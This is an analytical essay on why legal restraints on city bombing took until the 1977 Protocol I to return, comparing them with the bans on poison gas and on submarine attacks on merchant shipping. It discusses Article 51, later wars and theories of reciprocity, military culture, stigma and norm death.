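The victors' own conduct is the best explanation for the silence at Nuremberg about bombing cities, as Taylor said at the time. It also helps explain why Britain and the United States kept bombing out of the 1949 conventions. But it does not explain the whole delay. After 1945, whether a country expected to bomb cities again mattered more than whether it had already done so. The Soviet Union, also a victor, had done little strategic bombing and pushed for limits in 1949. The Allies' record on submarine warfare was no better than their record on bombing, yet the Nuremberg judges restated the rule on submarine warfare.

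Nuclear strategy is a likely reason for the delay. A government that hopes to deter an enemy by threatening its cities will not want to sign a rule against destroying cities. This fits the American and British stance in 1949, the fate of the 1956 draft, and the omission of the fourth principle from Resolution 2444. The strongest evidence is that the ban on area bombardment passed once it was separated from the question of nuclear weapons. The ICRC told governments in 1973 that its new drafts did not deal with nuclear weapons, and Britain and the United States recorded the same understanding when they signed Protocol I. Nuclear strategy explains the trials less well, because the Allies already had enough reason in 1945 to avoid discussing conventional bombing.

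The belief that war had been outlawed is the weakest explanation for the delay. It influenced the International Law Commission, and it may have given some governments a respectable excuse for not acting. But in 1949, 59 states wrote the four Geneva Conventions on the assumption that there would be more wars. They agreed to regulate prisons, hospitals and occupations, but left out bombing because powerful governments wanted it left out.

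None of these explanations shows why the delay ended when it did. There were more nuclear weapons in 1977 than in 1957, and Britain and the United States had not changed their minds about the Second World War. The main changes were that countries that had been bombed, or could imagine being bombed, now had a majority, and that the Vietnam War had made the old position hard to defend at home as well as abroad. According to Kosirnik, the nuclear objection was still France's main reason for staying out of Protocol I, which it did not join until 2001.

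## Did the 1977 Protocol restore the old limit or lower it?

Lawyers still disagree about whether Article 51 of Protocol I gave cities back the protection they had lost in the Second World War. The Red Cross considers the article a breakthrough. Some critics think the air powers wrote their wartime practices into it, and others think nobody can apply it. Most of the dispute concerns two clauses in the article's fifth paragraph.

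### What Article 51 forbids

The article first bans attacks on civilians as such, along with acts whose "primary purpose" is to terrorise them. It then bans indiscriminate attacks, which include any attack without a specific military objective. *IHL and the Use of Explosive Weapons in Populated Areas*, from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, gives the example of a commander who knows that the enemy keeps ammunition somewhere in a town but doesn't know where. She cannot lawfully shell the town in the hope of hitting the ammunition.

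Article 51(5)(a), the area-bombardment clause, adds a particular kind of raid to the list of indiscriminate attacks. Its wording needs to be read closely:

- "An attack by bombardment by any methods or means" covers artillery, rockets and naval guns as well as aircraft. The draft air rules of 1923 dealt only with aircraft, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Air Bombardment Regulation* (1934) criticised them for leaving out the soldiers and sailors who fought alongside the airmen.
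- "Treats as a single military objective" refers to how the attacker plans the raid. A crew that aims at a factory and misses has not broken this clause. A crew that aims at the middle of a district because it contains several targets has.
- "Clearly separated and distinct military objectives" is the hardest phrase. The ICRC's draft, which von Bernstorff and Mensching reproduce, covered objectives "at some distance from each other". The American delegation took "clearly separated" to mean far enough apart for an attacker to hit each one separately.
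- "A city, town, village" or any area with "a similar concentration of civilians" would include a refugee camp. It leaves out open country, so an air force may still carpet-bomb tanks spread across a desert.

The American reading ties the rule to the attacker's accuracy. Most British crews in 1941 missed by miles, so on this reading few objectives in any one city were separate. A crew with guided bombs can hit two buildings in the same street one at a time. The clause therefore becomes stricter as weapons improve, but it gives an air force with poor weapons more freedom to destroy. Spaight's wartime defence of area bombing had the same flaw. The ICRC (2020) makes no allowance for accuracy and calls the ban absolute and "not subject to feasibility".

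The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) weighs the expected civilian harm against the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". "Concrete and direct" seems to exclude distant hopes, such as eventually breaking the enemy's will by bombing. The civilian harm can be less immediate. The ICRC's *Explosive Weapons with Wide Area Effects* includes the illness that follows when an attack cuts the power to a water-treatment plant.

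Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the expected harm is excessive. They must give effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it. Civilians who stay behind after a warning keep their protection. If several objectives offer a similar advantage, attackers must choose the one that endangers civilians least. According to the ICRC, a state need not buy the most precise weapons, but a commander who already has them may have to use them.

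### One town, two layouts

Suppose a town has a rail yard, an arms factory and a barracks, all lawful targets. In one layout, they stand two kilometres apart with housing between them. Planners expect a raid on the whole town to kill 2,000 civilians, and separate attacks on the three sites to kill about 20 each. In the other layout, the sites share a fence and have housing all around them. Planners expect one heavy raid on all three together to kill 150 civilians in the nearest streets.

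| | Far apart among housing | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Area bombardment, Article 51(5)(a) | Forbids the raid on the whole town. Allows separate attacks on the three sites. | Does not forbid one raid on the three sites together. |
| Proportionality, Article 51(5)(b) | Forbids any of the separate attacks if about 20 deaths would be excessive for what that attack would gain. | Forbids the joint raid if 150 deaths would be excessive for what it would gain. |
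| Precautions, Article 57 | Forbids bombing the rail yard if cutting the line at a bridge outside town would bring a similar advantage with less danger. | Forbids the heavy raid if the attacker has guided bombs that would destroy the sites and spare the streets, and can feasibly use them. |

Only the area-bombardment clause applies without weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. In the spread-out town, it forbids the raid that would kill 2,000 people, even if the commander sincerely believes the raid would shorten the war. In the compact town, the commander has to judge whether 150 deaths are excessive.

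The defender partly decides which layout the attacker faces. Article 58 requires governments, as far as feasible, to keep military objectives out of densely populated areas. If a government ignores this, its people lose the protection of the clearest rule, though the attacker must still follow the others.

### The same town under the 1923 rules

Under Article 24 of the 1923 air rules, the town's distance from the fighting on land matters far more than its layout. If the town lay 200 miles behind the front, the Commission of Jurists would have forbidden the raid on the whole town in either layout. The jurists may also have forbidden attacks on just the three sites, because their ban covers the bombardment of "buildings" as well as cities. But they also told crews to spare a military target if hitting it meant bombing the population indiscriminately. That instruction would be odd if crews could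 never attack targets in towns. On this looser reading, an accurate attack on the factory was lawful.

Near the front, the 1923 rules become more permissive than the 1977 clause. The jurists allowed an air force to bomb a town there if it could reasonably presume that the town held enough troops to justify the danger to civilians. An air force could have cited this rule to justify flattening the town around the barracks. The 1977 clause forbids that in the spread-out layout, wherever the front is.

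The jurists also wrote a closed list of permitted targets, which did not include power stations. The 1977 definition has no list, so an attacker may hit a power station that makes an effective contribution to military action. However, the 1977 text explains "indiscriminate", which the jurists left undefined. The U.S. Naval Institute article warned in 1934 that the word was open to loose interpretation.

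The 1923 rules are stricter than the 1977 rules for cities far from the land fighting, as Hamburg and Tokyo were when they were bombed, but less strict near the front. Governments turned only the 1977 rules into law.

### Breakthrough, surrender or muddle?

Kosirnik calls the new rules on the conduct of hostilities the "major breakthrough" of Protocol I, and he has a strong case based on the text. Governments had hardly revised these rules since 1907, and no treaty in force had stated in general terms that armies must not attack civilians. Protocol I stated this, made serious violations war crimes, and barred states from using the enemy's violations to excuse their own. By October 1997, 148 states had joined.

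He is rightly less satisfied with the enforcement. The Protocol set up a commission to investigate serious violations, but states have to accept its authority separately, and by 1997 only 50 had done so. The commission and the detailed bombing rules also cover only wars between states, because the treaty on civil wars kept little more than a general ban on attacking civilians. When the Syrian government bombed eastern Aleppo, no treaty expressly forbade it to treat several targets there as one. The ICRC considers the ban on area bombardment customary law in civil wars too, but it is harder to prove that a rule is customary than that a state has signed a treaty.

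Von Bernstorff and Mensching see the same text as a defeat. They argue that the pre-war rules gave civilians clear protection, that the silence about bombing at Nuremberg and in the 1949 conventions eroded it, and that the Protocol then replaced it with a test weighing civilian losses against military advantage. Their best evidence is the drafting of the proportionality clause. Egypt, Algeria and ten other states wanted to ban attacks expected to cause incidental civilian losses, whatever the military advantage. The Nordic delegations would have allowed weighing only for civilians in the immediate vicinity of the target. The conference accepted neither proposal. It also changed the ICRC's "disproportionate" to "excessive", which the two scholars consider even weaker. The ICRC's representative defended the weighing test by arguing that "a good text was useless if it went unsigned, unratified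 and unimplemented".

They also object to the words "primary purpose" in the ban on terror. An air force that wants to frighten a population can always say its main purpose was to destroy a military target. In their view, the only tangible progress in 1977 was the ban on reprisals against civilians.

Von Bernstorff and Mensching are right about the weighing test and about who insisted on it, but their starting point is weaker. The 1923 rules were never binding, and they contained their own weighing test for towns near the front. Article 25 of the Hague regulations did bind states, but it protected only undefended places. Von Bernstorff and Mensching themselves report that both sides in the First World War bombed such places anyway and justified it as reprisal.

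The terror clause also leaves a smaller gap than they suggest. Portal's 1942 instruction made people's homes the aiming point, and Article 51 would forbid that as an attack on civilians, whatever its main purpose. Some of the opposition to the proportionality clause would also have helped civilians very little. Hungary and three of its allies proposed deleting the whole clause because it compared things "that were not comparable", but this would have removed the limit on incidental deaths without replacing it with a stricter one. So the 1977 text sets a lower standard than the one jurists proposed and diplomats praised between the wars, but air forces had never kept to that earlier standard in a major war.

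Parks, who was a senior international lawyer for the US Army, does not think there was a workable old limit to lower. His main complaint is about the proportionality rule. The socialist governments had rejected the idea outright, and he argues that the final wording let Western states claim the treaty contained it while the socialist states denied this. Yet the Protocol makes violating the rule a war crime. Parks thinks an American court would find a domestic law this general "void for vagueness", meaning that it gives people no fair notice of what is criminal. Supporters of the rule like to cite the destruction of a village of 500 people to kill one sniper, but he finds that they struggle to go beyond that example.

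Later trials support him up to a point. In 2011 judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, partly because they found that his forces had treated whole towns as artillery targets. They relied on shells that had landed more than 200 metres from any military objective. The appeal judges found no basis for the 200-metre standard, and in 2012 they acquitted Gotovina by three votes to two. An officer with ten minutes to decide will not find it easy to judge how far a shell may stray, since judges could not settle the question with years to study the evidence.

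But Parks accepts vague standards elsewhere. He recommends judging wartime commanders by the test in the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway as he retreated. An American court at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge because, given how the situation looked to him at the time, he could honestly conclude that "urgent military necessity" required the devastation. That phrase is no more precise than "excessive". The vagueness objection also has much less force against the area-bombardment clause, since anyone can see that the raid on the whole of the spread-out town is unlawful without a theory of proportion.

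Courts also still apply the proportionality rule. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian officials and commanders over missile attacks on Ukraine's power grid. One of the alleged crimes is causing clearly excessive harm to civilians. A trial would show whether judges can convict anyone of that crime, but Russia does not recognise the court's jurisdiction and is unlikely to hand the men over.

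### Who joined, and on what terms

Pocar, an international lawyer, considers it undisputed that Protocol I both codified existing law and developed it. But according to Sandoz in *Commentary*, the conference never clearly declared which rules were old and which were new. The distinction matters because a restated rule binds every state, while a new one binds only those that join the Protocol, unless it later becomes custom. Several important air powers have not joined.

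The Protocol came into force in December 1978. The Soviet Union ratified it in 1989 and Britain in January 1998, and France joined in April 2001. More than 170 states now belong, but the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Turkey and Iran do not.

The United States signed in 1977, but in 1987 President Reagan asked the Senate to approve only the treaty on civil wars. Kosirnik thinks the most important American objections, apart from the one to the ban on reprisals, were political. Officials disliked treating wars of national liberation as international conflicts, and they feared that the new status for guerrillas would help terrorists. Parks gives the vagueness of the proportionality clause as another reason. If Kosirnik is right about the order of importance, the refusal is weak evidence of whether the United States could accept the ban on area bombardment. Human Rights Watch points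 out that Article 48, the basic rule on distinction, paraphrases Resolution 2444, which the United States had supported in 1968.

Many of the states that did join attached conditions. Gaudreau counted nearly 150 declarations on Protocol I by 34 states. Britain, France and several others declared that "military advantage" means the advantage from an attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. In the invented town, this lets a planner count the combined effect of destroying the rail yard and the factory on the same night. That is reasonable for a single operation, but if planners counted the advantage from a whole campaign, almost any number of deaths would look small.

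Britain also reserved a right to carry out reprisals. If an enemy makes serious and deliberate attacks on British civilians, Britain claims it may take measures that Article 51 would otherwise forbid, but only to make the enemy stop, and only after a warning and a decision at the highest level of government. This reservation resembles those made to the 1925 gas ban, and it weakens the one part of the Protocol that von Bernstorff and Mensching count as progress.

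Britain declared in 1998 that the rules "introduced" by the Protocol apply only to conventional weapons, and France took much the same position in 2001. The British wording leaves older law in place, so under it the area-bombardment clause limits a nuclear attack on a city only if the clause restated existing law. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the principle of distinction applies to nuclear weapons, but it could not decide whether using them would always be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. A government that relies on nuclear deterrence has little reason to want the law clarified.

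### Bombing since 1977

The United States, Britain, France and Iraq were not parties to Protocol I during the 1991 Gulf War, but the American-led coalition still did not try to burn Iraqi cities. Middle East Watch, a human-rights group, estimated that about six weeks of air attacks directly killed at most 2,500 to 3,000 civilians, compared with 80,000 or more in one night in Tokyo. According to a US Defense Department report cited by the ICRC, the coalition also planned its ground campaign partly to avoid populated areas and decided against a landing at Kuwait City.

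The record was mixed. Asked about the bombing of Basra, an American general called it a military town, with installations interwoven with the city, which comes close to treating the whole city as one objective. Iraq fired about 40 missiles at Israel that were too inaccurate to aim at anything much smaller than a city. The coalition also attacked Iraq's power stations, which the 1923 list would have spared. The loss of electricity disabled water and sewage treatment, and the demographer Beth Daponte estimated that worsened health conditions after the war killed about 111,000 Iraqis. Her estimate is far less certain than the number of people killed directly by the bombs, but even a fraction of it would exceed that number.

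The war is only moderately useful as evidence that the old limit was restored in practice, because the coalition was winning easily and had little to gain from burning Baghdad.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a more direct test, because both countries belong to Protocol I. Whatever orders Russian commanders gave in Mariupol, the Protocol did not protect the city. Russian forces shelled and bombed it for nearly three months in 2022, and the UN human rights office estimated that the attacks and fighting damaged or destroyed up to 90 per cent of its residential buildings. Researchers who counted new graves there estimated at least 8,000 more deaths than normal. Across Ukraine, UN monitors had verified about 15,000 civilian deaths by the end of 2025, and they believe the true figure is considerably higher.

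Israel has not joined Protocol I but accepts distinction and proportionality as customary law. By the ceasefire of October 2025, Gaza's health ministry had recorded more than 67,000 Palestinian deaths in two years of war. The figure covers ground fighting as well as bombing and does not separate fighters from civilians. Israel said it had killed roughly 20,000 fighters, which would still mean that most of the dead were civilians. UN satellite analysts found damage to about four-fifths of Gaza's buildings, some of it from ground fighting and demolition.

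Israel denies deliberately attacking civilians and says that Hamas placed fighters, weapons and tunnels among and beneath homes. UN investigators reject that account and have accused Israeli forces of directing attacks at civilians. If Israel's description were accurate, Gaza would resemble the side-by-side layout, in which the area-bombardment clause gives civilians little protection and their safety under the law depends almost entirely on proportionality. The clause also sets no limit on cumulative damage, so an air force can wreck most of a city by attacking separate objectives one at a time, and each attack may look lawful to the officer who plans it.

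### How much do precision weapons explain?

The deliberate burning of large cities from the air has almost disappeared, but the Protocol cannot have started the decline. American bombers were still burning Korean cities in the early 1950s. The practice had already changed a great deal by the raids on Hanoi in December 1972, more than four years before the treaty.

The low civilian toll of the coalition's bombing in 1991 owed a lot to where commanders chose to bomb, as well as to better weapons. A crew that can hit a factory has less reason to burn the district around it and gives up less by obeying the law. But only about 8 per cent of the munitions the coalition used were guided. The coalition saved many of these for targets in cities and dropped most of its unguided bombs on troops in open country.

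Precision explains much less about how many civilians die when armies fight inside cities. American commanders called the later air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria the most precise in history. In *It's Time to Rethink the Law of Armed Conflict*, Andresen contrasts that claim with the findings of Airwars, a monitoring group, which found credible evidence that coalition strikes killed between 8,252 and 13,157 civilians. He knows of no evidence that the strikes were generally unlawful. He explains this by arguing that the 1977 rules assume fighters and civilians will mostly be in different places. He wants lawyers to consider the character of the whole area an attack affects, which would bring the law closer to the 1923 rules.

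His proposal would protect more people than the present law, but it would also reward a force that hides among civilians, and governments refused a milder version in the 1970s. His diagnosis is more persuasive. A guided bomb that lands where the crew aims it can still kill civilians if the crew aims at the wrong building or if families live upstairs from the right one. On 13 February 1991 two laser-guided bombs hit their intended target, a bunker in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad. American planners had taken it for a command post, and the bombs killed more than 400 civilians sheltering inside.

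According to an American intelligence estimate, 40 to 45 per cent of the munitions Israel had dropped on Gaza by December 2023 were unguided. Using more guided bombs might have saved some people, but not those inside the buildings Israel meant to hit. In Ukraine, accurate weapons have also made it easier to attack civilians deliberately. UN investigators found in 2025 that Russian drone operators around Kherson, who could see their targets on video, had hunted civilians on foot and in cars.

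## Why do some restraints return and others not?

By 1977 governments had put three broken restraints back in writing: the bans on gas, on sinking merchant ships without warning, and on area bombardment. Many of the same governments took part each time, which makes the three worth comparing.

| | Poison gas | Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Area bombardment of cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from the war's end to a new text | Under 7 years (1918 to 1925) | 3 years to a treaty that never took effect, 11 to one that did (1922 and 1930) | 32 years (1945 to 1977) |
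| Military value of the banned method | Modest against troops with masks, high against people without them | Very high against islands that live on imports | Disputed, and lower once crews could hit single buildings |
| The victors' own record | Britain and France had used gas heavily, after Germany | Mostly clean in 1918, much like Germany's by 1945 | Britain and the United States had burned far more cities than their enemies had |
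| Who pressed for the rule | The United States, Robert Cecil, Poland, Switzerland | Britain, with American drafters | The Red Cross and newly independent states |
| How visible a breach is | Investigators can usually show that someone used gas, but may need years to show who | The sinking is obvious, but often not whether the crew had a warning | The damage is obvious, but not what the attacker aimed at |
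| What later wars showed | Held between the main powers in 1939–45, failed in Ethiopia, China and later Iran | Collapsed within seven weeks in 1939 and on the first day of the Pacific war | No burning of Iraqi cities in 1991, but the wrecking of Mariupol in 2022 |

How quickly governments restate a rule is a poor guide to whether forces will obey it. Governments restated the submarine rule soonest and most often, but navies dropped it almost at once. The visibility of violations doesn't predict obedience well either, since everyone could see a burned city. The rows on military value and on who pressed for the rule are better guides, though neither accounts for all three cases.

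### Did armed forces only give up what they did not need?

Lin (2017), who fears that AI-enabled weapons could undo the laws of war, concludes from submarine warfare that governments ignored humanitarian motives once the rules made their forces less effective. The evidence on submarines supports him, because navies would have had to give up most of their sinkings to follow the rule. German submarines sank more than twelve million tons of shipping in the First World War, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service*. American submarines later sank more than half of the merchant tonnage that Japan lost.

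Gas fits this explanation less well. It gained little ground against masked troops, but it would have been valuable at particular moments, such as the Normandy landings or the fighting in Japanese caves, and commanders still did not use it. City bombing fits even worse. British and American air staffs expected it to cripple German industry, yet German arms output kept rising until the second half of 1944. The air staffs abandoned the restraint for an advantage that was smaller and later than they had promised. These decisions depended on how useful commanders believed a method to be, and those beliefs need explaining too.

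In *Cooperation under Fire*, a 1995 study of these same three methods in the Second World War, Legro argues that each armed service had a culture, a settled view of how it ought to fight, and that it kept the restraints that suited this view and pushed against the others. Britain's air force had justified its existence as a separate service by promising to win wars through bombing. Germany's submarine arm had trained before the war to attack convoys, whereas British admirals thought of the submarine mainly as a weapon against warships. Armies that wanted to move quickly had little use for gas.

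Legro's theory explains why the submarine rule broke down, which the legal texts cannot. The rule was the most precise of the three and had the broadest formal acceptance, but the German navy had organised its submarines around breaking it. The theory also has a practical advantage over arguments from military value, because an observer can check training, budgets and war plans before a war starts. Military value is easy to infer after the fact, since anyone who knows that an army did not use a weapon can find reasons why it was not worth using.

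The American submarine campaign does not fit his argument well. Before 1941 American submariners had trained mainly to scout for the battle fleet and attack warships, so their habits should have favoured restraint. Yet they received orders to sink merchant ships on the first day of the war. The value of cutting off Japan's imports seems to have overridden the service's culture.

Legro's account of bombing is also disputed. Morrow, in *Order within Anarchy*, a 2014 book on compliance with the laws of war, points to Germany's own willingness to bomb civilians and its inability to answer the later Allied campaign in kind. On that view, the German air force did less damage to cities than the British air force because it lacked heavy bombers. But it lacked them partly because of choices it had made in the 1930s about what an air force was for, so Morrow's explanation is hard to separate from Legro's.

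### What treaties add to the threat of retaliation

Morrow's own explanation is reciprocity. He argues that each side learns from a treaty what to expect from the other and what the other will treat as a breach. The parties then enforce the treaty themselves by responding to violations with violations of their own.

In his account, a government weighs the added loss from breaking a rule, *c*, against the increase in its chance of winning the next battle, *p*, and how much better it is to win that battle than to lose it, *V*. It breaks the rule if *c*/*p* is less than *V*. In an invented example, using gas would add 5 units of loss through retaliation and disruption and raise an army's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. Five divided by 0.1 is 50, so the army gains from using gas only if winning the battle is worth more than 50. Early in a long war, one battle may be worth 20, but when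 the enemy is one defeat from surrender, it may be worth 80.

Most first breaches should therefore come early, because a government that gains from breaking a rule at the outset has no reason to wait. If both sides hold back at first, the side close to victory should be more likely to break the rule later, because it gains the most from one more win. This contradicts the common belief that desperate losers break the rules.

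The submarine record matches the first prediction almost perfectly. City bombing matches it less well, since Britain loosened its rules in stages through 1940 and 1941, when it was far from winning. In 1945 the United States was close to defeating an enemy that could barely strike back. Under the model, gas is most tempting in that situation, but the United States did not use it.

Morrow also tested his argument statistically, comparing more wars in this way than anyone else has. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009), a draft of the later book, covers every war between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991. His team split each war into pairs of enemies and judged how each side treated the other in nine areas, including gas, bombing, conduct at sea, prisoners and civilians. This gave 947 cases with supporting evidence. He found full compliance in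 41 per cent of them, only minor or infrequent violations in 32 per cent, and frequent major violations in 21 per cent. In the other 6 per cent, the parties ignored the rule altogether.

Restraints on gas had the best record, and those protecting civilians had the worst. Morrow explains the ranking by who is able to break each rule. A soldier cannot fire a gas shell unless his superiors supply one, so an enemy who sees gas knows that somebody senior decided to use it. But any soldier with a rifle can kill a prisoner or a civilian, and the enemy cannot tell whether he acted on orders. Retaliation can then easily punish a government that was trying to comply, and both sides can end up committing violations that neither planned. Submarine warfare and bombing rank in between because a captain or a pilot makes the decision.

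When both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, their responses to each other's violations were between 28 and 162 per cent stronger than when only one side or neither had ratified it. A treaty therefore deters the first breach but also makes the response to a breach harsher. The autumn of 1939 seems to fit this pattern. Britain and Germany had both accepted the submarine rule, and each treated the other's conduct as a release from it.

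Without the threat of a response, ratification made little difference except among democracies. Democracies that had ratified behaved better, while those that had not had the worst record of all, partly because of American bombing. Non-democracies that had attached a reservation to a treaty committed somewhat more violations than those that had not, but Morrow found no significant effect for democracies. If that pattern held for the Geneva Protocol, France's reserved right to answer with gas clarified its commitment and was not a sign that it was more likely to break it.

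Some of these results are weaker than they look:

- **Gas.** Morrow's team assumed that every state could have made chemical weapons, and recorded compliance whenever the specialist literature mentioned no use. Two poor countries that fought for a week without owning a gas shell therefore count as two successes for the ban. This inflates the record of the gas ban as a restraint.
- **Bombing.** He writes that no state has ever signed a treaty on aerial bombing, which overlooks Protocol I. Few of the wars he studied came after it, so his coding would not change much. But all the bombing cases end up on the side without a treaty. In the four areas where individual soldiers have least scope for violations, both sides complied fully in 57 per cent of pairs when both had ratified and 37 per cent when neither had. Some of that gap may come from bombing itself and not from ratification.
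- **Submarines.** His category for conduct at sea covers all naval warfare, so its fairly good average says little about submarines.

*Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of the published book, repeats the book's figures on prisoners in the Second World War: about 4 per cent of the Western soldiers whom Germany captured died in its camps, against 57 per cent of the Soviet ones. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the convention on prisoners, and the Soviet Union had not. Reciprocity surely protected British and American prisoners, since their governments held German ones. But the Nazi leadership also regarded Slavs as inferior and planned to let millions of them starve, so we cannot tell from these figures how much the Soviet Union's failure to ratify mattered.

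In Morrow's theory, ratification is useful because it reveals which governments mean to comply. Chilton also worries that once nearly every state has joined a treaty, as with the Geneva Conventions of 1949, membership reveals almost nothing. He concludes that campaigners should not push reluctant governments into signing. That advice follows from the theory, but the history does not fit it neatly, since Germany broke a submarine rule it had accepted and the United States observed a gas ban it had not ratified.

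### Stigma

The American record on gas is the best argument for a different kind of explanation. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, argue that fear of retaliation does not adequately explain why governments have refrained from using chemical and nuclear weapons, and that an explanation must include the weapons' moral standing. Price (2018), in a reissue of his 1997 book *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*, asks why gas carries such a stigma when people have objected to new weapons since the crossbow and usually got used to them. Part of his answer is that diplomats happened to single gas out in 1899, before any army had it, so its first large-scale use already looked like a transgression.

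The stigma still has effects that the number of victims does not explain. Price (2013) points out in *The World's Red Line* that the sarin attack near Damascus moved outside powers to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties in Syria had not. Retaliation played no part, because the people gassed had nothing to retaliate with.

Submarines are a hard test for this explanation because they also carried a stigma. The sinking of the liner *Lusitania* in 1915 killed 1,198 people and became one of the most notorious acts of the war, yet in 1941 the American navy adopted unrestricted submarine warfare, which Americans had condemned.

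The most likely reason is that the outrage was at one way of using the submarine rather than at the submarine itself, which remained respectable because it could lawfully attack warships. Navies kept building submarines and training crews, so they could drop the restraint with one signal to boats already at sea. Bombers were in a similar position. Under the Protocol, gas shells had no lawful use except, for many governments, in retaliation for gas, so an army that used them first would obviously be breaking the rule. Elihu Root had wanted a gas rule simple enough for the public to judge, and in this respect he was right. A stigma probably lasts longer when it covers a whole weapon than when it covers only one way of using it.

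The stigma against gas was never universal. Italy, Japan, Egypt and Iraq all used it, and outrage abroad did not stop them. The stigma seems to have added some restraint beyond the fear of retaliation where governments cared about their reputation, but much less elsewhere.

### Can a broken restraint die?

Retaliation, military habit and stigma mainly affect whether armed forces obey a rule. Whether the rule survives on paper is a separate question, which political scientists discuss as the death of norms (shared standards of behaviour).

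Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, argue that a norm is in danger when the states that challenge it are stronger than the states that defend it. Such a norm dies if it is also precise and circumstances are changing, because nobody can stretch it to fit them. A vague norm in a stable setting survives, but with a narrower meaning. Their 2012 article emphasized punishment, arguing that when early violators go unpunished, others copy them until the norm collapses. They counted the rule against unrestricted submarine warfare as a norm that had died.

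The submarine rule fits these conditions closely. It was exact about lifeboats and places of safety, but radio, aircraft and armed convoys had changed the war it was written for. The old rule on bombing undefended towns was vague, and officials reinterpreted it, as expected for vague norms under the theory, although air power was far from stable in 1940. Gas is harder to place because the ban was fairly precise and chemistry was changing fast, so the theory can explain the ban's survival only if its defenders were the stronger side. They were, but mostly because the strongest powers had decided not to use gas, and that decision still needs explaining.

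In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) reject the claim that the norm on submarine warfare died, and argue that norms in general rarely do. They argue that scholars rely too much on compliance to measure a norm's strength, and treat each norm in isolation. A norm usually belongs to a larger body of rules that helps it recover. Over a longer period, a norm that seemed to be in decline can reappear in a modified form. They find that norms others have declared dead had instead become obsolete, been replaced or been modified.

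The bombing rules support Percy and Sandholtz's argument well. A lawyer writing in 1950 would have had good reason to call those rules dead, but would have been wrong. The submarine case supports their argument only as a matter of law. The Nuremberg judges restated the rule and it remains law, though according to CIMSEC the law on submarines and survivors is still among the least developed parts of the law of war. No navy has since fought a submarine campaign against merchant shipping on the scale of the 1940s, so no one knows whether a navy that stood to gain from one would hold back. Percy and Sandholtz also set a very demanding standard for the death of a rule, which is that it must cease "to exist in any form". By that standard, a rule could survive while every navy ignored it.

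This disagreement is partly about measurement. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, a survey of the field, finds that scholars measure a norm's robustness in very different ways and so often reach competing conclusions. Separating text from practice removes much of the disagreement about submarines, because the rule survived in the text but failed in practice.

How governments break a rule may affect whether it can come back. In *death to norms* (2012), a post on the political-science blog Duck of Minerva, Charli Carpenter discusses Ryder McKeown's research on American interrogation after 2001. McKeown suggests that a government harms a norm more by arguing that it no longer applies than by violating it and denying the violation. Carpenter finds the idea promising but unproved. Deitelhoff (2013) similarly distinguishes disputes over whether a rule covers a particular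 case from disputes over whether the rule is justified at all, which are more dangerous to the rule.

The wartime deceptions seem more useful in hindsight than they did at the time. Britain's Air Ministry hid the bombing of workers' homes, the German navy blamed mines for some of its sinkings, and even James Spaight argued only over which civilians deserved protection. Nobody in power had publicly defended a general right to kill civilians, so the delegates of the 1970s could describe their new rules as old ones without having to refute anyone. But the deceptions also kept the public from objecting to what was hidden from it.

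### Guilt, interest and pressure from weaker states

The victors' guilt slowed the return of a restraint when they also had a continuing interest in the weapon, but their record alone does not explain the delay. The Allies had used gas heavily too, but because Germany had begun the large attacks, the Allies could condemn gas after 1918 without accusing themselves. After 1945, the victors found bombing harder to condemn, and nuclear strategy gave them a reason to keep it available.

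The Lieber Institute's article explains that Britain led the effort against submarines partly to protect its lead in surface warships and its maritime trade. The rule therefore had a powerful sponsor from the start, and it came back quickly. But it would also have left a country with a weak surface fleet, such as Germany, with no good way to attack British trade. A restraint that favours one side so heavily gives the other a lasting reason to break it. The gas ban spread its benefits more evenly, because every state, industrial or not, feared other states' factories.

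City bombing is the one case in which weaker states did most of the pushing for limits. Giovanni Mantilla's *Lawmaking under Pressure* (2020) describes how such pressure helped get rules for civil wars into the treaties of 1949 and 1977. He found that powerful governments gave way when they were isolated in a negotiation and did not want to be seen blocking humanitarian law, and that they then worked to keep the wording loose. The outnumbered Western governments did much the same over bombing when they accepted a limit on incidental deaths but kept it vague.

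This kind of pressure could get the majority a treaty text, but it could not make the United States join the treaty, and the majority had no air force to retaliate with if a state broke the rule. In Morrow's terms, the rule had little reciprocity behind it. The bombing of Mariupol, in a war between two parties to Protocol I, suggests that a text may do little to protect a city when the attacker expects no equivalent retaliation.

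### How much three cases can prove

The table compares three cases on six factors, so almost any theory will fit at least one row. With so few cases, nobody can hold five factors constant and vary the sixth. The cases aren't independent either. Root drafted the gas and submarine articles at the same conference, and both faced their main test in the same war, between largely the same enemies.

A more serious problem is that all three restraints came back in text, which is why people still write about them. Without a case in which recovery failed, a study of them can't show what prevents recovery. A fair sample would include restraints that governments let lapse, such as the ban on dropping explosives from balloons, which nobody renewed after the First World War. McKeown complains of a "nice norm bias" in his field, which has spent far more effort on how humanitarian norms arise than on how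 they fail.

It is also very hard to tell whether governments held back because of a rule or because the weapon was of little use to them. They most readily ban weapons they do not much want, and the ban then looks successful. One way to tell is to compare a banned weapon with an equally gruesome one that was allowed. In 1945 American troops did not use gas on Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels, but they did use flamethrowers and napalm, often against the same positions. Horror at how the men would die cannot explain the difference. The ban and its stigma may explain it, but so may the difficulty of handling gas close to one's own troops, and this comparison alone is not enough to establish which.

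A few cases can refute a general claim more easily than they can establish one. The submarine rule had a clear text that every major navy had accepted, and it collapsed anyway, so a clear text is not enough. The ban on area bombardment returned although the victors had been the worst offenders, so a guilty victor can delay a restoration without preventing it. Restraints probably hold best when the banned method is of limited use, the enemy can answer in kind and the line is easy to see, but only one of the three cases, gas between the great powers, met all these conditions.

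## Have loosened rules on approving force been tightened again?

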